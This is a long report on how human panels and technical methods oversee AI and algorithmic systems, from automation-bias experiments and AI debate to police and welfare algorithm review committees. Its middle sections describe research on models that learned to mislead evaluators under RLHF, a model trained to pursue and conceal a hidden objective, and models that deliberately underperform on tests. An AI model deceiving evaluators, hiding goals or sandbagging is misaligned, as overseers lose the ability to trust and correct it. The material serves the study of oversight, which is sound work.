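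Explanations may be more useful to a panel than to someone reviewing a single case, because a panel that reviews a whole system has to assess the model. Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) gave people explanations of a model that predicted reoffending. Different kinds of explanation helped people assess different qualities of the model, such as its accuracy or fairness, but did not make predictions more accurate, fair and reliable all at once. The content of an explanation also matters. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness led to fairer parole decisions.

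### Why real panels might do better

Participants in most of these experiments had less skill and less at stake than members of an expert panel. Workers in the first group experiment earned a dollar for the main session, plus 40 cents for each correct prediction. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared paid online participants with practising tutors on decisions about tutoring. When the AI suggested a wrong answer without giving reasons, the tutors were still wrong 66 percent of the time, compared with 75.5 percent for the online participants.

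Training may also help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found less automation bias in a sample from the US Military Academy than among the general public. The academy's teaching could be the reason, or it may admit people who were already less prone to the bias. Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, the type of participant made no significant difference, so replacing online workers with experts would probably not remove the problem.

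The participants also had little information, and they could not order another test, question the developer or take a week to think. No one can tell from eight facts about a defendant whether that person will reoffend, and COMPAS itself was right in only 57 percent of the cases that Chiang and colleagues used. A panel that is dissatisfied with its evidence can ask for more, as the FDA's chatbot panel did when it called for independent trials. None of these experiments let people do this, so they did not measure one of the most useful things a panel does.

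People may also defer to algorithms less at work than they do in a laboratory. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions. This is some reassurance about automation bias, but judges who pay little attention to risk scores will also miss good advice.

### Why real panels might do worse

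Other features of the experiments made the reviewers' task easier than a panel's. Every question had a right answer that the researchers knew. In both group experiments on reoffending, participants first practised on cases where they learned what the defendant had done, so they could see how often the AI was wrong. Panels rarely get such feedback, and some of their questions depend partly on values.

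The experiments also had nobody trying to win approval for the AI, whereas a real panel hears from a sponsor who chose many of the tests and can answer objections. The systems were much simpler than those in use in late 2026. COMPAS produces a risk score, and the Joint Research Centre trained its models on data from 528 people. Current language models can defend a wrong answer fluently. They also outperform people at many more tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding a person made results worse when the AI outperformed people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, although its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

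The experiments also contained far more errors than a panel is likely to see. COMPAS was wrong in more than 40 percent of cases. If a system made 100 errors in 10,000 cases, and reviewers rejected its advice at the same rates as the individuals in the first group experiment, they would catch 47 of the errors but also reject about 3,660 correct answers. Only about one objection in 80 would be justified. Reviewers who knew the system was this reliable would presumably object less often, but they would probably also miss more errors. A panel reviewing such a system would learn little from a random sample of its decisions, and would need someone to search for the conditions in which the system fails.

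## Methods that let weaker judges check stronger systems

A panel can get help finding a system's failures. A second AI system can argue against the first, specialists can inspect the model, and for a few kinds of question a computer can check every step of the reasoning. Researchers call the study of such methods scalable oversight, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes its aim as designing procedures that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. Much of this work is about training AI, but a panel faces a similar problem when it oversees a system it does not understand.

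### How a debate can expose a false claim

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. The judge may be unable to check either argument as a whole, but the two sides can narrow their disagreement to a point the judge can check.

Suppose two systems have each read 1,024 welfare files. One reports that 40 of them contain a payment error, and the other reports 41. A judge who has time to read only one file asks both systems how many of the first 512 files contain an error, and how many of the rest do. Because their totals differ, the systems must disagree about at least one half, so the judge splits that half and asks again. After ten rounds the disagreement concerns a single file, which the judge reads. A system that reports every count correctly will always win, provided the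 judge can recognise a payment error.

Debate can help a weaker judge only if at least one debater knows the truth and argues for it. Two systems trained on the same data may make the same mistake, and then the judge has no disagreement to examine.

The question must also split into parts a judge can check. In 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes described debates in which a dishonest side built its case from many plausible steps, and the honest side could not point to the one that was wrong. If an argument has 100 steps, each with an independent 99 percent chance of being sound, the whole argument has only a 37 percent chance of being sound, but a judge who examines any one step will almost always find nothing wrong.

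### What happened when judges watched AI systems debate

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. Two copies of a language model read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds, while the judge saw their arguments but not the story. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text. Other judges heard from a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

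| What the judge had | AI judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 48% correct | 60% correct |
| A single adviser | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 93% | about 89% |

(The last human figure comes from an earlier study of people answering similar questions, and Khan and colleagues expected it to be a little low for theirs.)

After a debate, people who had not read the story did nearly as well as people who had read it. Their error rate was 12 percent with debate, compared with 22 percent with a single adviser.

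Khan and colleagues then made the AI systems more persuasive, mainly by having them draft several arguments and use the most convincing one. This made AI judges more accurate in debates but less accurate when they heard from a single adviser. In debates, the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more, perhaps because the story contained better evidence for it. A single adviser gained most from the extra skill when arguing for the wrong answer, and had no opponent to rebut it.

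A panel that hears only from the sponsor is much like a judge with a single adviser. An opponent also needs to know the evidence. Both debaters in this experiment had read the story, but the AI devil's advocate that Chiang and colleagues added to their groups had no information about the training data of the system it challenged.

Letting human judges question the debaters did not improve accuracy, perhaps because someone who hasn't read the story doesn't know what to ask. Judges were good at recognising when they might be wrong. They were at least 75 percent confident on 65 percent of Khan and colleagues' questions, and they were right on 94 percent of those. A panel could similarly answer the questions it was sure about and ask for more evidence on the others.

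Khan and colleagues trained 30 people as judges and kept the 21 who performed best, so the human judges were not a random sample. They also note that two experiments published in 2022, which used human debaters and only one or two turns, found that debate did not help people answer hard reading questions.

Without the verified quotations, a debater could have invented a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge would have had no way to tell. The debaters were better informed than the judges but not necessarily better at reasoning, so letting the judges read the story would have closed the gap. A panel reviewing an advanced model might have to read millions of documents to close its gap, or no such documents might exist.

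Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, studied other kinds of gap between judges and debaters, including in mathematics, coding and logic. They used weaker language models as judges and stronger ones as debaters. Debate beat a single adviser on every task when the researchers assigned the adviser's side at random. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but gave mixed results when both had the same information.

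That is a serious limitation for AI oversight, because a panel may have all the files and still be unable to follow the reasoning. But the judges were all language models, and in Khan and colleagues' experiment people judged better than AI systems with every method.

### As the gap in ability grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) asked how the chance of successful oversight changes as the overseer falls further behind the system it oversees. They had AI systems of different abilities play four games in which one side acted as overseer. In one game the overseer judged a debate, and in another it looked for a flaw planted in code. The other two were Mafia, in which players try to identify hidden enemies, and a war game.

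They measured general ability on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 10 times as much as that opponent when they play each other. Skill at each game rose with general ability, but only within a range. Systems below that range were too weak for extra general ability to help, and those above it had little left to gain.

Engels and colleagues also studied a chain of overseers, in which a trusted system checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. With a gap of 400 points, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7 percent of the time in debate, 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10.0 percent in the coding game and 9.4 percent in the war game. The rates fell further for stronger systems.

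A chain is vulnerable because one mistake can put an untrustworthy system in charge of all the later checks. If each check succeeds 90 percent of the time and failures are unrelated, a chain of five succeeds only 59 percent of the time. With fewer checks, each must cover a wider gap and is more likely to fail.

These percentages come from a theory fitted to games between AI systems, so they don't estimate how often a human panel would miss a fault. Nobody has measured where a panel of doctors or engineers would fall on the same scale. The differences between the games are more useful, because they suggest that the same panel could be adequate for one task and hopeless at another. Overseers did far better at choosing between two argued cases than at finding a hidden flaw in code.

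### Answers that persuade without being right

Companies train language models partly by having people rate the models' answers, then making highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This works well as long as people can tell which answers are good.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with evaluators who had only a few minutes to judge answers to reading questions or computer code. Training made the models better at convincing the evaluators but not better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for reading questions and 18 points for programming. The researchers had not told the models to deceive anyone, but training rewarded answers that looked right, even when they were wrong.

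In a further test, the researchers rewarded models only for correct answers. Accuracy rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the training did not reward better explanations, so evaluators often said they were unsure. A panel that compared two systems by reading their explanations could therefore choose the less accurate one. It would do better to test both systems on questions with known answers.

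Newer experiments suggest that people still struggle to resist a persuasive AI. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared conversations in which language models argued for true claims with conversations in which they argued for false ones. True and false claims were equally persuasive to people who had little confidence in their first answer, but false claims did relatively worse with people who were already confident of the truth.

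However, people were often wrong even when they were confident. They were at least 90 percent confident in only 21 percent of their first answers, and 45 percent of those answers were wrong. Arguing for the truth also gave AI systems less of an advantage than it gave human persuaders. This may be because the AI systems were more persuasive in general, in which case the advantage could shrink further as models improve.

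These results suggest a panel should be careful about asking a system to explain itself, especially when the members know little about that kind of system. They don't contradict the debate experiments, because the models Wen and colleagues trained had no opponent.

### What a blind audit found

An audit can search for a fault without relying on the model's account of itself. But it is hard to tell how good an audit is when nobody knows whether a fault exists. One solution is to plant a fault and see whether auditors find it.

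In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), researchers led by a team at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective. They first trained it on invented documents about errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to one document, for example, reward models gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these errors. It also exploited others that the training had never rewarded, which indicated that it had learned the general objective of scoring well with reward models, regardless of what users wanted. Further training taught it not to reveal this objective.

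Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. Three of them could examine the model's weights (the numerical settings that training produces) and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only send the model inputs and read its outputs, and did not find it.

The successful teams searched the training data, probed the model's behaviour, and used a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. They found the objective without needing to understand the whole model.

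With only four teams, the result could be due to chance. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. Internal access included both weights and data, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The training data contained documents about the errors the model was exploiting, but a model with an accidental fault may have no such documents in its training data. The auditors were also AI researchers, so a panel without their skills would need to hire people who had them.

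Still, there are good reasons to expect access to matter, because each kind gives reviewers a different way to find a fault.

| What reviewers can examine | What it lets them do | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Try many requests and look for bad replies | A failure under conditions nobody thought to try |
| Training data | Look for missing groups, errors and unwanted lessons | What the model learned from the data |
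| Weights | Study internal activity, or retrain a copy to see what it can do | Activity that current tools cannot interpret |
| Company records | Find failed tests, complaints and earlier versions | Problems the company never looked for |

In Chiang and colleagues' 2024 experiment, for instance, anyone who could have counted the defendants in the training data would have had a strong clue that one group was missing.

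Access matters even more when a model's test behaviour is misleading. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applies the planted-fault approach to models that deliberately underperform. A reviewer who sees only the outputs may be unable to tell a model that can't do a dangerous task from one that can but gives poor answers when tested. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for the UK's AI Security Institute that many of the properties that help overseers catch a frontier model's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

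### What a proof checker settles

Mathematics offers the clearest case of people checking AI work they may not understand. In a proof-checking language such as Lean, an author writes a theorem and its proof as computer code. A program then checks that every step follows from the earlier steps and the basic rules. If any step fails, the program rejects the proof, whether a person or an AI wrote it and however convincing the argument sounds.

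A proof checker can have bugs, as Lean has had, but people can test one checker much more thoroughly than they could test every new proof. Reviewers more often have trouble making sure that the code states the right theorem.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. The faulty version is false because it covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement, though nobody could prove it.

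A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because someone can prove it. Fermat proved his Last Theorem for n = 4. A Lean proof of that case alone would pass every check, but anyone who presented it as a proof of the full theorem would be wrong.

Readers can make a similar mistake about real results. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena counted about 38 theorems, out of 290 with code, for which the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code might have assumed it did.

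Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. An AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem, relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the most important ones.

A reviewer with full access to the code may still need the developer's help to run the checker. When Anthropic asked the blog's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him access to a much larger one. This help probably did no harm, since anyone with enough computing power can repeat the check.

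### What the Yang–Mills committee had to judge

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The question had been open for decades. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI described its new manuscripts as "raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organise groups to understand them.

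Five unusually well-qualified experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, set out to check the Yang–Mills proof. Arthur Jaffe had helped write the official description of the problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for solving it in full. Michael Douglas had recently co-written *Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026), which presents a Lean proof about a simpler quantum theory.

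In the second of its public statements, on 3 November, the committee said it was checking whether the definitions and the statement of the problem matched the standard ones, and comparing the Lean code with the written proof (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). Lausson (2026) reports in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the written proof ran to 1,147 pages.

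By 25 November the committee had accepted the proof, but Douglas and colleagues had found two faults in the submission. The formal theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work the proof relies on.

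Lean could not have detected either fault. It had verified a theorem, but only people who knew the physics could say whether it was the theorem OpenAI had announced. Assigning credit requires knowing the history of the field and judging what each contributor added. The people best able to do this often did the earlier work or know those who did, so they could have a conflict of interest.

The committee was good at detecting problems and was free to publish what it found, but its effect was mixed. Its stronger tests gave readers a better reason to accept the result. However, the credit was still inadequate when the committee reported, and the committee had no power to make OpenAI correct it.

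The committee's decision to withhold the proof from other researchers while checking it also caused, in its own words, "a good deal of controversy". It thought the errors it found justified a short, fixed delay, but it decided that a group applying such a policy should not also set it. On 25 November it released all the remaining material it held, marked as unassessed, and said it would stop delaying releases until physicists had discussed the policy openly.

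A correct proof may also leave people without much understanding. The Clay Mathematics Institute wrote in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) that the principles behind its prize rules concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". The update was mainly about the Riemann hypothesis, another prize problem, and followed the announcement of a formally verified proof. For oversight, correctness is often enough. A panel can safely approve software with a proven safety property even if no member can follow the proof, as long as the members understand exactly what the property is.

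### How many public decisions have an exact standard?

Very few decisions in welfare, policing or medicine can be stated as exactly as a theorem, although parts of them can. A programmer could prove that benefits software always pays the amount set by a formula, or that an insulin pump never delivers more than a fixed maximum dose. People would still have to check the statement being proved, as the Yang–Mills committee did. Lawyers would have to confirm that the formula matches the statute, and doctors that the maximum dose is safe.

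The most disputed decisions often depend on facts or values that a proof cannot supply. Whether a claimant committed fraud depends on what the claimant did and knew. A proof that a police algorithm never uses race as an input would not rule out discrimination, because the algorithm may use addresses, which can reveal much the same information. No one has formally defined what makes a chatbot safe for a depressed teenager.

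An agency can still check smaller parts of these decisions exactly. It could require an AI system that recommends stopping someone's benefits to quote its evidence from the case file, and use ordinary software to confirm that every quotation is genuine, as Khan and colleagues did with their stories. A reviewer would then know that the evidence was real, but not whether it was complete. A quotation from a bank statement could look like proof of undeclared income when a letter elsewhere in the file explains that the money was a loan. To catch such omissions, the panel needs to hear from somebody who has read the whole file and has a reason to argue the claimant's side.

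## Local panels that review police and welfare algorithms

Some local panels already include people who can argue for claimants. In Amsterdam, a council representing benefit recipients considered an algorithm for screening welfare applications. New York City asked a task force of officials, academics and campaigners to recommend rules for its automated decisions. In the English West Midlands, a committee of academics, local residents and others has advised on police algorithms since 2019.

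### The West Midlands committee

The committee advises the chief constable, who runs the police force, and the elected Police and Crime Commissioner, who oversees it. *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first specialist committee of its kind in UK policing. The committee has no budget or powers of its own. It meets in private every three months, and the commissioner's office publishes most of its papers and minutes. Members can recommend approving a project, approving it with minor or major amendments, or rejecting it. They can also ask for more information or advise on a policy already in use.

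The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner advertised for panel members in national publications and at local universities. Members have included specialists in law, computer science and philosophy, and a criminal defence lawyer.

In November 2019 the committee considered a tool called Most Serious Violence. Its developer was the National Data Analytics Solution, a project that West Midlands Police led for several forces with money from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The tool scored people already known to the police to predict which of them would commit a first serious violent offence with a gun or knife within two years.

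Members received the National Data Analytics Solution's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019), which covered the data, the modelling steps and the recommendations of an internal reviewer. The developers thought the tool was nearly ready for use, although no outside body had evaluated it. They expected 54 of every 100 people it picked out in the West Midlands to commit such an offence.

Nearly all the members thought 54 percent was very low, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Minutes and Advice* (2019). Nick Dale, the police superintendent presenting the tool, replied that only about 1,300 of the 2.4 million people in the data had committed a first offence of this kind. Members asked how many people on the list the police already considered high risk, and what the police would do to people the tool had wrongly picked out. They also asked for a review that included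 a data scientist, and voted unanimously to request more information.

Nobody seems to have noticed a warning sign in Dale's reply. If 1,300 people in 2.4 million commit the offence, a random list would be right about 0.05 percent of the time, so the developers were reporting a result 1,000 times better than chance. A specialist in predicting rare events might have asked whether something had gone wrong, because that result is extraordinary for a first offence. Members objected that the reported accuracy was too low, but it turned out to be greatly overstated.

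### Who found the coding flaw

In March 2020 the tool's developers, the National Data Analytics Solution (2020), told the committee that they had found a coding error in the definition of the training data while preparing the tool for use. They now thought they could not predict first gun or knife offences "with any degree of precision" from the available data. The developers' November list of the internal reviewer's recommendations did not mention the error.

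The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2020) records members' comments on this news. One was glad that the team had found the flaw by evaluating its own work, but warned that an inaccurate model could have harmed young people. Another asked why the team was exploring new versions before it had worked out why the first one failed.

By July the developers had a version that predicted serious violence whether or not it was a first offence or involved a weapon. They proposed using it alongside Guardian, an existing police scheme that selects people for help in avoiding knife crime. The National Data Analytics Solution (2020) tested the combination on one set of past records. Guardian's method picked 65 people, of whom 24 (37 percent) committed serious violence within two years. The new tool also flagged 29 of the 65, and 13 of those (45 percent) committed serious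 violence.

That was a weak case for the tool. With so few people, the improvement could easily be due to chance. Concentrating on the 29 would also have missed 11 of the 24 people who did become violent. The developers called the results preliminary and said the tool was not ready for use.

The committee unanimously advised rejecting the tool. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Minutes and Advice* (2020) gives the reasons: members still did not know how it would improve on current practice, why its accuracy was good enough, or what would protect young people from unjust treatment. They had raised these concerns before without getting clear answers. One member felt the project was "being pushed forward no matter what".

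The project stopped, and the National Data Analytics Solution's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2021) described it as paused because it involved predictive analytics. A police or data lab representative told Oswald and colleagues that the committee's doubts about accuracy were part of the reason. The committee can take only limited credit, because although it doubted the first version before anyone knew about the error, it advised rejection only after the developers had disclosed the error and returned with a different model.

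### Questions that did not require reading the model

Members had more success with questions about a tool's data and purpose. Another police model, used to manage known offenders, predicts which of them will move on to very harmful crimes. After the committee raised concerns about bias, the police removed records of stops and searches that had found nothing. A police representative told Oswald and colleagues that removing the data had not made the model less accurate. Members also asked whether the remaining data could reveal a person's ethnicity indirectly. The developers had not thought to check, and when they did, they concluded that it could not.

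A committee member took the developers' figure of about 60 percent to mean that a tool for finding cases of modern slavery would miss many of them. The developers replied that the tool found 60.6 percent of true cases and failed to identify 17 percent. Those figures cannot both be shares of the true cases. A tool that finds 60.6 percent of them misses 39.4 percent, so the member was right to worry. The committee advised using the tool only to supplement other methods, and asked for future results to be given as the numbers of people correctly identified, wrongly identified and missed.

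But the committee could also overlook a serious problem in figures it had received. Tests of the offender model between September 2021 and April 2022 found it 92 percent accurate, but only 38 percent of the people it flagged went on to commit very harmful crimes. These and the other test results imply that about 54 in every 1,000 offenders committed such crimes. The model would flag 41 of them, along with 66 people who did not. Its 92 percent accuracy was not reassuring, because a model that flagged nobody would have been right about 95 percent of the time.

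The share of correct flags had fallen since the first tests. The committee received the evaluation at its November 2022 meeting, but Oswald and colleagues found no comment on the decline in the minutes of that meeting or later ones. Minutes are not a full transcript, so somebody may have raised it. The developers later rebuilt the model, with better results.

### Little time and no follow-up

Lack of time made such oversights more likely. The July 2020 meeting covered eight projects in two and a half hours, including a break, which left less than 20 minutes for each. When members wanted to know more about how a knife-crime model worked, someone commented, according to the minutes, that this was "not the forum" for such questions. At the same meeting, the committee asked for fewer projects and for papers that lay members could understand.

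The problem remained three years later. According to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee recommendations* (2023), members worried that a tool for assessing stalking offenders would produce many false alarms and miss unusual offenders, but they ran out of time and needed another meeting. Thames Valley Police's data ethics committee instead reviews each project at least three times and acts as a steering group, according to the College of Policing. Members get more time to learn about a project but may find it harder to reject one they have helped to steer.

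West Midlands members also told Oswald and colleagues that projects did not come back to the committee once they were in use. Such a panel can judge how the police plan to use a tool, but it may never learn about its actual use. Astrachan, Kharel and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Criminal Justice*, found a similar weakness in US federal advisory committees. They are quick to set up, but small staffs and political turnover make it hard for them to monitor a technology over time.

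### Did the police follow the advice?

Oswald and colleagues interviewed ten committee members, six people from the police and the data lab, and ten community representatives. One police representative could not remember ignoring any recommendation. Another complained that finished tools sat unused while staff waited for the committee's permission, although the decision belonged to the chief constable. A committee member, however, said that the developers did not always understand the problem their revisions were supposed to fix.

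These interviews are useful evidence, but they are not independent. Oswald has chaired the committee since it began, and Paterson-Young was also a member. *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI* (Oswald, 2022), an earlier study, used a method that Oswald compared to that of an "observing participant". The authors had unusually good access, but they were partly assessing their own work. Outsiders would struggle to check their conclusions because no public document systematically records whether the police followed each recommendation.

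The panel, which has since been renamed, gives a more recent assessment of its work in the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25*. The report describes an AI chatbot that answers calls to 101, the police non-emergency number. After members raised concerns, the police arranged for callers to be told they were not talking to a person, and a redesign let them skip the chatbot and speak to a person. The panel also sent the stalking tool back for further development. The report does not mention any advice that the police rejected.

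The panel is also not fully independent. The commissioner appointed its chair and provides its staff, and in 2024–25 the commissioner's chief executive became a member. Even so, the earlier committee advised against a Home Office project that its local police force was leading.

### New York's task force without a list

The first version of a 2017 New York City bill would have required city agencies to publish the source code of their algorithms. The City Council passed a different version that December, which became law in January 2018 and instead created the Automated Decision Systems Task Force. The task force had to recommend which systems the city should regulate, how people could get an explanation of a decision, and how agencies should test for discrimination and deal with harm. City officials led the task force, and its other members came from universities, advocacy groups and companies.

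The law did not give the task force a right to inspect the systems, and the city never gave members a list of the ones in use. In April 2019 two members, the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich and the technology researcher Solon Barocas, told the City Council that they needed information about real systems to make useful recommendations.

Without a list of real systems, even defining an automated decision system was difficult. A broad definition might cover every spreadsheet that ranks applicants, while a narrow one might exclude a simple scoring rule that decides who gets housing. With a list, members could have checked which systems a definition covered.

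The task force published general recommendations in November 2019, including a central office to oversee the city's algorithms. Mayor Bill de Blasio created a post of algorithms management and policy officer by executive order. In December, the AI Now Institute, a research group whose co-founder Meredith Whittaker had sat on the task force, published a shadow report called *Confronting Black Boxes*. It criticised the city for withholding information and involving the public too little, and made more detailed recommendations than the task force had.

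The outside members correctly identified the obstacle and complained about it in public, but they had no power to remove it. In 2022 a new city law required agencies to report annually on the algorithmic tools they used.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam was much more open about Smart Check, a model meant to flag welfare applications to investigate for error or fraud. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project in 2025. The model used 15 characteristics of each applicant, excluding nationality and gender. The designers had reason to be careful because the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud.

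City officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, which advises Amsterdam on behalf of benefit recipients. Its members objected to the whole idea. They thought the model would treat people asking for help as suspects, and they did not think better engineering would solve that. The city went ahead with testing.

The first version wrongly flagged applicants with non-Western nationalities more often than other applicants, even though nationality was not an input. The developers reduced the difference by reweighting the training data so that some past cases had more influence on what the model learned.

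In 2023 the city tried the adjusted model on real applications for three months. This time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens and women. A correction that balances errors on past cases may not balance them on new ones, because the applicants and their circumstances change. The model also did no better than the city's caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The city abandoned the model that November.

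The tests led to that decision, not the Participation Council. But they could not have resolved the council's objection, because the council had asked why the city should use a computer to look for suspicious applicants at all, and reweighting changed which applicants the model was most likely to wrongly flag.

### What lay and affected members contributed

The three panels did very different jobs, which makes a simple ranking misleading.

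| | West Midlands | New York City | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Members questioned the violence tool's value, but its developers found the coding error | Members could not examine systems the city had not identified | The council objected to the purpose, and the city's tests found the bias |
| Independence | The commissioner supplies the staff, but members advised rejecting a police-led project | City officials led the task force, but outside members criticised the city publicly | The council openly opposed the city's plan |
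| Effect | The police changed several tools and dropped one partly because of the advice | The mayor created an oversight post, but members never got their list | The city ran the pilot despite the objections |

People who could not read the models raised some of the decisive questions. They asked what a tool would add to existing practice, what would happen to someone it wrongly flagged, and whether the authority should be making such predictions at all. A developer can build an accurate model without answering any of these questions, and the West Midlands developers had not answered them when they described the violence tool as nearly ready.

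Lay questions did not uncover the coding error or predict how Amsterdam's bias would reverse. Finding those problems required examining the training data or running the model on new cases. The West Midlands committee is also an imperfect test of what lay people can do, because many of its members are academics. Several people told Oswald and colleagues that it needed more people from the communities the police serve. A benefit recipient knows things about a welfare investigation that a computer scientist probably doesn't, but that knowledge can shape the plan only if the authority asks for it before the plan is settled.

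### The cases nobody can study

Case studies cannot show what would have happened without a panel. The police might have dropped the violence tool anyway once they saw how poorly it performed. Three cases are also too few to separate the effect of a panel's membership from the effects of its access, its powers and the politicians it advises.

The panels that researchers can study are probably unusual. The West Midlands committee is easy to examine because the commissioner publishes its papers. An authority willing to publish them may also be more willing to take advice. A panel that met in secret, or stopped meeting after officials ignored it, would leave much less evidence.

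Some systems also run for years with little public attention. Wilding and Burgess investigated one such database in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*. Bristol's city council and the local police launched it in 2016, and it holds records on close to half a million people, including police intelligence and mental health records. For many years, few of those people knew anything about it.

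## Expert panels that advise governments on AI

The West Midlands committee could question the people who built tools for its own police force. Panels that advise national governments or international bodies mostly deal with systems that private companies built, often in another country, and need outside help to get information from those companies.

Three panels that advise governments on AI have started work since 2024: the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, the European Union's scientific panel, and the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The EU panel advises the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The UN panel assesses evidence for governments worldwide.

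| | FDA committee | EU panel | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members | FDA | The European Commission | The UN General Assembly |
| Who chooses the subject | FDA | Usually the AI Office, but members may start work on an alert themselves | The panel, which must also report every year |
| Where company information comes from | FDA, sponsors and speakers | The companies, if the AI Office agrees to ask them | Published research and companies' own disclosures |
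| What the recipient must do with the advice | Nothing | Decide whether to act on an alert | Nothing |

### Advice on devices that did not exist

The FDA committee first met on 20 and 21 November 2024 to discuss medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text, images or other material. The FDA wanted advice on what evidence a company should supply before selling such a device, how to manage the risks, and how to monitor the device in use. These questions are hard partly because device makers often build on other companies' language models, so they may be unable to tell a panel what data their own products were trained on.

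At the second meeting, in November 2025, members discussed an imaginary therapy app for depression. They could judge the clinical risks for adults and say what evidence they would demand, but they struggled with the question about children. Bhatt, the chair, said concern had left them "a little bit speechless". FDA could reasonably take this as a reason for caution, but it gave the agency no standard to apply. Neither a company that wanted to sell such an app for teenagers nor the FDA reviewer who received its application could learn from the discussion what evidence would be enough.

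The devices were hypothetical, so neither meeting tested whether the committee can detect a fault. Members had no trial results to question and no transcripts to check for dangerous replies. The meetings do show that the committee can help decide what a regulator should ask for, which is useful but easier than finding the flaw in a sponsor's evidence.

The effect of the advice is also hard to see. FDA's August 2026 discussion paper covered the same three subjects the agency had put to the committee 21 months earlier. The committee may have influenced how FDA framed the paper, but the agency was still collecting opinions.

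### Who sits on the EU panel

In June 2026 the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced that 60 experts had been appointed to the panel, the most that *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows. Under the regulation, members serve for two years and can serve again. During that time they may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that people could reasonably see as compromising, including relevant interests of close family, and the panel's secretariat must publish the declarations.

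The ban covers only current jobs, and two members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. Their experience could help the panel notice what a company has left out of an answer, which is the usual argument for appointing insiders.

Most of the members work in academia, according to the European Commission, but the industry could still influence them. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter from an Irish civil liberties group, warned the Commission that AI companies had invested heavily in academia to influence regulators indirectly. A professor may have no personal contract with a company but work in a department that depends on its grants. Published declarations are the main safeguard against such ties, and they only work if members take a broad view of what they must declare.

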